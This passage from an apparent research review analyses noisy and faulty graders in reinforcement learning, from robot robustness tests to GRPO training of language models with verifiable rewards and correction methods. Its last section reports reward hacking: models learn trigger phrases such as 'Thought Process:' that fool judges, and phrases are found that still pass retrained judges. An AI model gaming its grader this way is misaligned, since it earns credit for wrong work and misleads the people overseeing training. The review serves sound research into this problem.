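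Chen, Hu and colleagues tested noisy observations, noisy actions, changed dynamics and delays separately in Hopper. A version of SAC trained with varying physical parameters did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. A version of PPO trained against an adversary that falsified its observations did best under both observation noise and action noise. Its success under action noise is plausible, because a policy that receives false observations takes wrong actions and has to recover from them. The researchers conclude that the disturbance a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict where it does best.

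The size of a disturbance also poorly predicts the harm it does. In a test of a robot controller that works from camera images, blurring changed the images by 13% and cut performance to a third of its original level. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

The researchers also tested the best robust algorithm of each kind under combined disturbances. In Hopper they varied friction, masses and motor strength, pushed the robot, and added noise and delays to its actions. In Pusher they combined changed dynamics with sensor noise, irregular timing and a displaced goal. The combined disturbances lowered scores more than any single one did, to less than half of their undisturbed level. Neither combination included reward noise.

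They disturb rewards in a separate set of Hopper training runs, then test the agents without noise. The errors are Gaussian, uniform or constant, all of the same size. This design is useful because only the constant error can change the best policy in Hopper. In a further test, they withhold rewards and deliver them together every 4 to 64 steps. The total stays the same, but the agent has to work out which actions produced it.

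Khraishi and Okhrati apply all three of their perturbations (reward noise, observation noise and random early endings) during training only. They highlight that TD3 failed under Gaussian observation noise with a standard deviation of 1 at all six noise frequencies. Reward noise with the same standard deviation on every step lowered TD3's average score by only about 4%. However, a standard deviation of 1 means something different for a joint angle than for a reward, so this doesn't show that TD3 is inherently more sensitive to observation noise.

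The table shows when each study applied the noise. A dash marks a channel it didn't test on the tasks in question.

| Study and tasks | Rewards | Observations | Actions | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, PPO in HalfCheetah | training | throughout, or after | throughout, or after | – |
| Khraishi and Okhrati, five robots | training | training | – | training (early endings only) |
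| Liu and colleagues, five robots | – | after | after | – |
| Satheesh and colleagues, four robots | – | after | after | after |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues, Hopper | training | after | after | after |

None of these studies measures one algorithm under all four kinds of noise with the same timing, and none includes DQN. An experiment to fill this gap would train each algorithm with noise in one channel at a time, then test every policy with and without that noise. Testing without noise would show how the noise affected learning, and it is the only comparison that treats rewards and the other channels alike. Testing with noise would show how much performance the agent still loses to faulty readings or motors after learning to allow for them.

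## Do the findings hold for language models trained with fallible graders?

A language model that answers maths questions usually receives the question intact, and its answer reaches the grader unchanged. The noise then comes mainly from the grader's errors, so this setting is closer to the reward-noise experiments than to training a robot with faulty sensors.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes an answer and an automatic grader gives it 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For maths, the grader usually compares the final result with an answer key. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests. Another language model, called a judge, can grade answers that a simple program can't check.

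*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors these graders make. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and some judges accept a response containing only a colon. In one test on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

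### How GRPO uses the grades

The usual training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It has no value network. Instead, it samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}{\text{std}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}$$

It then updates the model with PPO's clipped objective. If two answers out of eight are correct and the grader makes no mistakes, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader marks one of the correct answers wrong, the other correct answer gets 2.65, and the mismarked one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. When all eight grades are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

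The grader is a channel with two reward levels, so $e_+$ is the share of correct answers it fails and $e_-$ is the share of wrong answers it passes. The determinant of its confusion matrix is

$$J = \det(C) = 1 - e_+ - e_- = (1-e_+) - e_-$$

which is the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The rule-based checker in the MATH-500 test has $J = 0.90$ and the judge has $J = 0.50$. Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant $e_-$. Each answer also gets only one grade, so a constant error can't build up over many steps as it does in CartPole.

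### The threshold between progress and reversal

*Rate or Fate?* (January 2026) follows the probability $p$ that the model answers a given question wrongly. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the grades:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = 1 - e_+ - Jp$$

Here $q$ is the share of answers that pass. The update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this gap times $p(1-p)$, because GRPO can compare right and wrong answers only when both occur. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in a second factor of $p(1-p)$:

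$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right other than $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers become rarer if $J > 0$ and more common if $J < 0$. At $J = 0$, only chance moves the model. This is the affine condition again, with $J$ as the slope.

In this analysis, any grader with $J > 0$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, so noise affects only the speed of training. The paper estimates that training takes about twice as long at $J = 0.5$, but the slowdown can be much greater near the end. Suppose $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, and the model starts with half its answers wrong. By the equation above, reducing its error rate to 1% takes about three times as long as with a perfect grader, and reducing it to 0.01% takes almost 30 times as long. With a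 perfect grader, $\sigma$ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which enlarges the remaining advantages. False negatives stop $\sigma$ from continuing to shrink because some correct answers always fail.

Noise does change the end point if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages answer probabilities far from their original values. A lower $J$ weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy. The analysis also assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly, since otherwise GRPO has no correct answers to reinforce.

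The paper tests its predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. The researchers flipped the test results at random, turned the KL penalty off and averaged the results of five runs. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| $e_-$ | $e_+$ | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
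| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the scores still far apart, so the common end point is still only a prediction.

The equation fits the speeds less well. If every problem behaved like the average one, the collapse at $J = -0.1$ should take more than a thousand times as long as the gain with clean rewards, but both happened within 1,410 steps. The paper suggests one cause may be that, as the model gets worse, more of its answers exceed the length limit and automatically score 0.

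At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its formulas for late training, but these predict the opposite, since progress should slow near the end only when there are false negatives. The equation does correctly predict that false positives do more harm early in training. When most answers are wrong, false positives raise $\sigma$ and so shrink the advantages. At the starting accuracy, learning should be more than twice as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone, or about 25% faster with the groups of eight used here.

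### Tolerance in 2025, damage in 2026

Two papers from 2025 suggested that language models could tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards on some questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% it learned nothing, as expected from the threshold. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

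In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points and answer keys meant to be entirely wrong raised it by about 24, compared with 29.1 for correct answer keys.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026) re-examined those wrong keys, which were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct but had been rejected because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. After checking the whole set with stronger models and by hand, the researchers removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

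They then trained the same model on this set. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the school competitions AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Training on wrong keys raised accuracy on the first attempt, but when allowed several attempts, the model scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

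The researchers also varied the share of wrong keys and found no safe level. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. On its own, a 1.5-point loss could easily be chance, since a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. But the losses kept growing with the share of wrong keys, which is evidence against a safe level.

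When 50% of the answer keys were wrong, none of the five GRPO variants intended to improve on it clearly beat plain GRPO. The variants included some with different clipping rules and one that discards groups with equal grades. All five scored between 3.1 and 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained with correct keys.

Human errors had a similar effect. The researchers checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 372 (62%) that were faulty. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

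### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Unlike a random flip, a wrong key makes every correct answer to its question fail, so $e_+ = 1$ and $J = -e_-$, which is negative whenever the model can produce the answer in the key. Suppose 20% of questions have wrong keys, and a quarter of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the key. The average $J$ is still 0.75, but on a fifth of the questions the reward favours the same mistake every time, and sampling more answers doesn't average this out.

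If the model never produces the answer in the key, all its answers fail, every advantage is 0 and the question only wastes computing time. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the general point that a label affects training only if the current model can produce answers that match it. The wrong keys in the March 2026 experiments were close to the worst case, because they came from the same model that the researchers then trained. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher with these keys than with correct ones.

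However, the contrast between random flips and wrong keys doesn't explain why Qwen still learned when Lv and colleagues flipped every reward on 40% of the questions, which made $J$ −1 on those questions. One possible reason is that a flipped question rewards all wrong answers, which may have little in common, while a wrong key rewards one mistake that the model already tends to make.

Flipping the grades of a whole group of answers can do less harm than flipping individual grades. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, whereas flipping 10% of individual grades lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalisation probably contributes to this difference. If all eight answers to a question are correct, flipping every grade changes nothing, because the grades are still equal. Flipping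 only one grade gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65.

The training set-up also matters. The same survey describes experiments in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These experiments used a KL penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping of the probability ratio. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

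### How can random rewards help?

Coin-flip rewards give $J = 0$, so training on them should produce no improvement. They added only 0.6 points in the coding experiment, but 21.4 in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Correct answers among the wrong keys can't explain that gain, because coin-flip rewards don't use an answer key.

The March 2026 paper also tested a different kind of noise, "random annotations", in which each answer key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Most groups of 16 answers get only zero rewards and produce no update. When one answer happens to match the random number, it has an advantage of 3.87, so the few updates that occur strongly favour accidental matches.

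*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from coin-flip rewards to clipping. PPO's clipping rule stops rewarding increases in a word's probability once it has risen by 20%. The limit is 0.024 for a word that starts at 0.02, but 1.08 for a word that starts at 0.9, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely choices more than likely ones, so random updates can strengthen behaviors the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such behavior is reasoning by writing code, which tends to accompany correct answers.

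A second explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which also trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed rapidly with inverted ones, while random and incorrect rewards made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B too, but not in Llama or in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. On a benchmark without such signs, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

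Memorisation can't fully explain the gains either, because models outside the Qwen family sometimes benefit too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports such gains from random rewards, and argues that the bias from clipping is too small to produce learning by itself. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle. The model almost never wrote code before or after training, so the rewards must have strengthened a different habit.

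*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-flip rewards on strings of random words and symbols. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. According to the paper, a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. How much this helps depends on the initial model.

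Part of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers measure the starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no extra training. Qwen2.5-7B's starting score of 4.82% in the reward-flipping experiment probably reflects trouble with the expected format more than a lack of mathematical ability, and a model can learn a format from very noisy rewards.

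The mechanism is still in dispute, but a rise in a Qwen model's MATH-500 score is clearly weak evidence that a noisy grader is good enough. This affects much of the field, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use Qwen.

### Correcting the grades

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt the surrogate reward to GRPO. With two reward levels, the surrogate only shifts and rescales the grades, and GRPO's normalisation would undo both changes. They therefore pass the corrected value directly to the update, bypassing normalisation, and call this the backward correction.

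Their forward correction needs only $e_+$. It gives each answer a fixed weight in the update:

$$w = \begin{cases} e_+ & \text{if the answer passes} \\ e_+ - 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, a correct answer has an average weight of $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and a wrong one has an average weight of $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. On average, the updates don't directly reinforce correct answers, but their share grows because wrong answers become less likely. The forward correction also avoids dividing by $J$, which makes the backward correction noisy when $J$ is small.

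Cai and colleagues estimate $e_+$ during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker marks wrong. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. "Second opinion" means that the small model's verdict replaces the checker's in that sample, with no other correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Judge | Second opinion | Second opinion and forward correction |
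|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beats the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For every model, training on the judge's grades gives worse results than training on the checker's, and it leaves Llama below its starting point.

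It's less clear why the correction works. The forward weight is the grade minus the constant $1 - e_+$, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of a policy update. When $J > 0$, the raw grades already give the right direction on average, so the gains must come from something else, such as less variance or a different balance between easy and hard questions once the normalisation is gone. A test with deliberately wrong estimates supports this reading. When the true $e_+$ was 0.2, using values from 0.1 to 0.3 in the forward correction made little difference.

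Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The grader passed 20% of wrong answers and failed 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. $J$ was therefore at least 0.35 for every format, yet uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. An improvement that large suggests that the uncorrected run was unstable and that the corrections fixed the instability.

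The forward correction fails when the errors are tied to particular questions, because a single error rate can't show which answer keys are wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested it as one of the five variants and gave it the true noise rate. The correction still didn't recover the loss from wrong keys, and on the database task it stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points behind training on corrected examples.

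*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (June 2026) uses the surrogate reward in PPO. The judge receives only the instruction and the final screenshot. For each operating system, the researchers estimated the judge's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes. The table shows the share of test tasks completed.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
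| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw grades | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected grades | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw grades | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected grades | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected grades do better than raw grades in all six comparisons. The paper's headline gain of 5.1 points is for separate agents, while the average gain for the shared agent is 1.6 points. Without error bars, it's hard to know how much of either gain is due to chance.

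Here the correction could help by removing the constant average reward that the judge's errors give to failures. The agent gets its reward at the end of a task, and discounting makes a late reward worth less. If the judge passes 20% of failures and $\gamma = 0.99$, failing after 10 steps earns 0.18 on average and failing after 50 steps earns 0.12, so raw grades create a slight incentive to give up early. After the correction, both average 0. According to the paper, however, the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches screens that were rare in the calibration tasks.

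### When the model learns to fool the grader

Every correction above replaces all passes with one number and all fails with another. A wrong answer that the grader passes therefore gets the same corrected reward as a correct answer that passes.

Suppose a judge passes any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. If the judge makes no other mistakes, $J$ is 0.99 and the grader looks excellent. But on a hard question where the other seven answers fail, an answer with the phrase has an advantage of 2.65. As the model learns to use the phrase more often, $e_-$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* still gives the direction at each moment as $J$ changes, but it can't predict how $J$ will change, because that depends on what the model discovers. The faulty tile on Everitt and colleagues' grid led to the same problem.

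Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in the grader of simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader passed any answer containing the trigger word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on how much advantage the trigger gave and how often the model used it at the start of training.

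Models also learn to trick graders that have no planted errors. In one experiment in the survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Such tricks probably develop on hard questions, because an honest answer rarely earns a reward there. A trick gains no advantage if all the other answers are correct.

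Many false positives never become tricks that the model learns to use. In one study, incomplete tests for Python problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and the share of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps. The model may also have to be capable of the trick. Llama-3.1-8B hacked its grader little or not at all after training on examples that included some hacking, whereas two Qwen models of similar size learned to do it within 100 steps.

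A grader's error rates also depend on which model writes the answers. In one test outside reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing them became stronger. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a grader's errors can't be detected from its grades alone.

Trusted grades from another source help, but the model may need many of them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a run that had plateaued was only delayed when a perfect grader was used on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse took a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Another group retrained judges on the phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses the group had seen on two datasets. A new search still found phrases that got 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers past the retrained judges.
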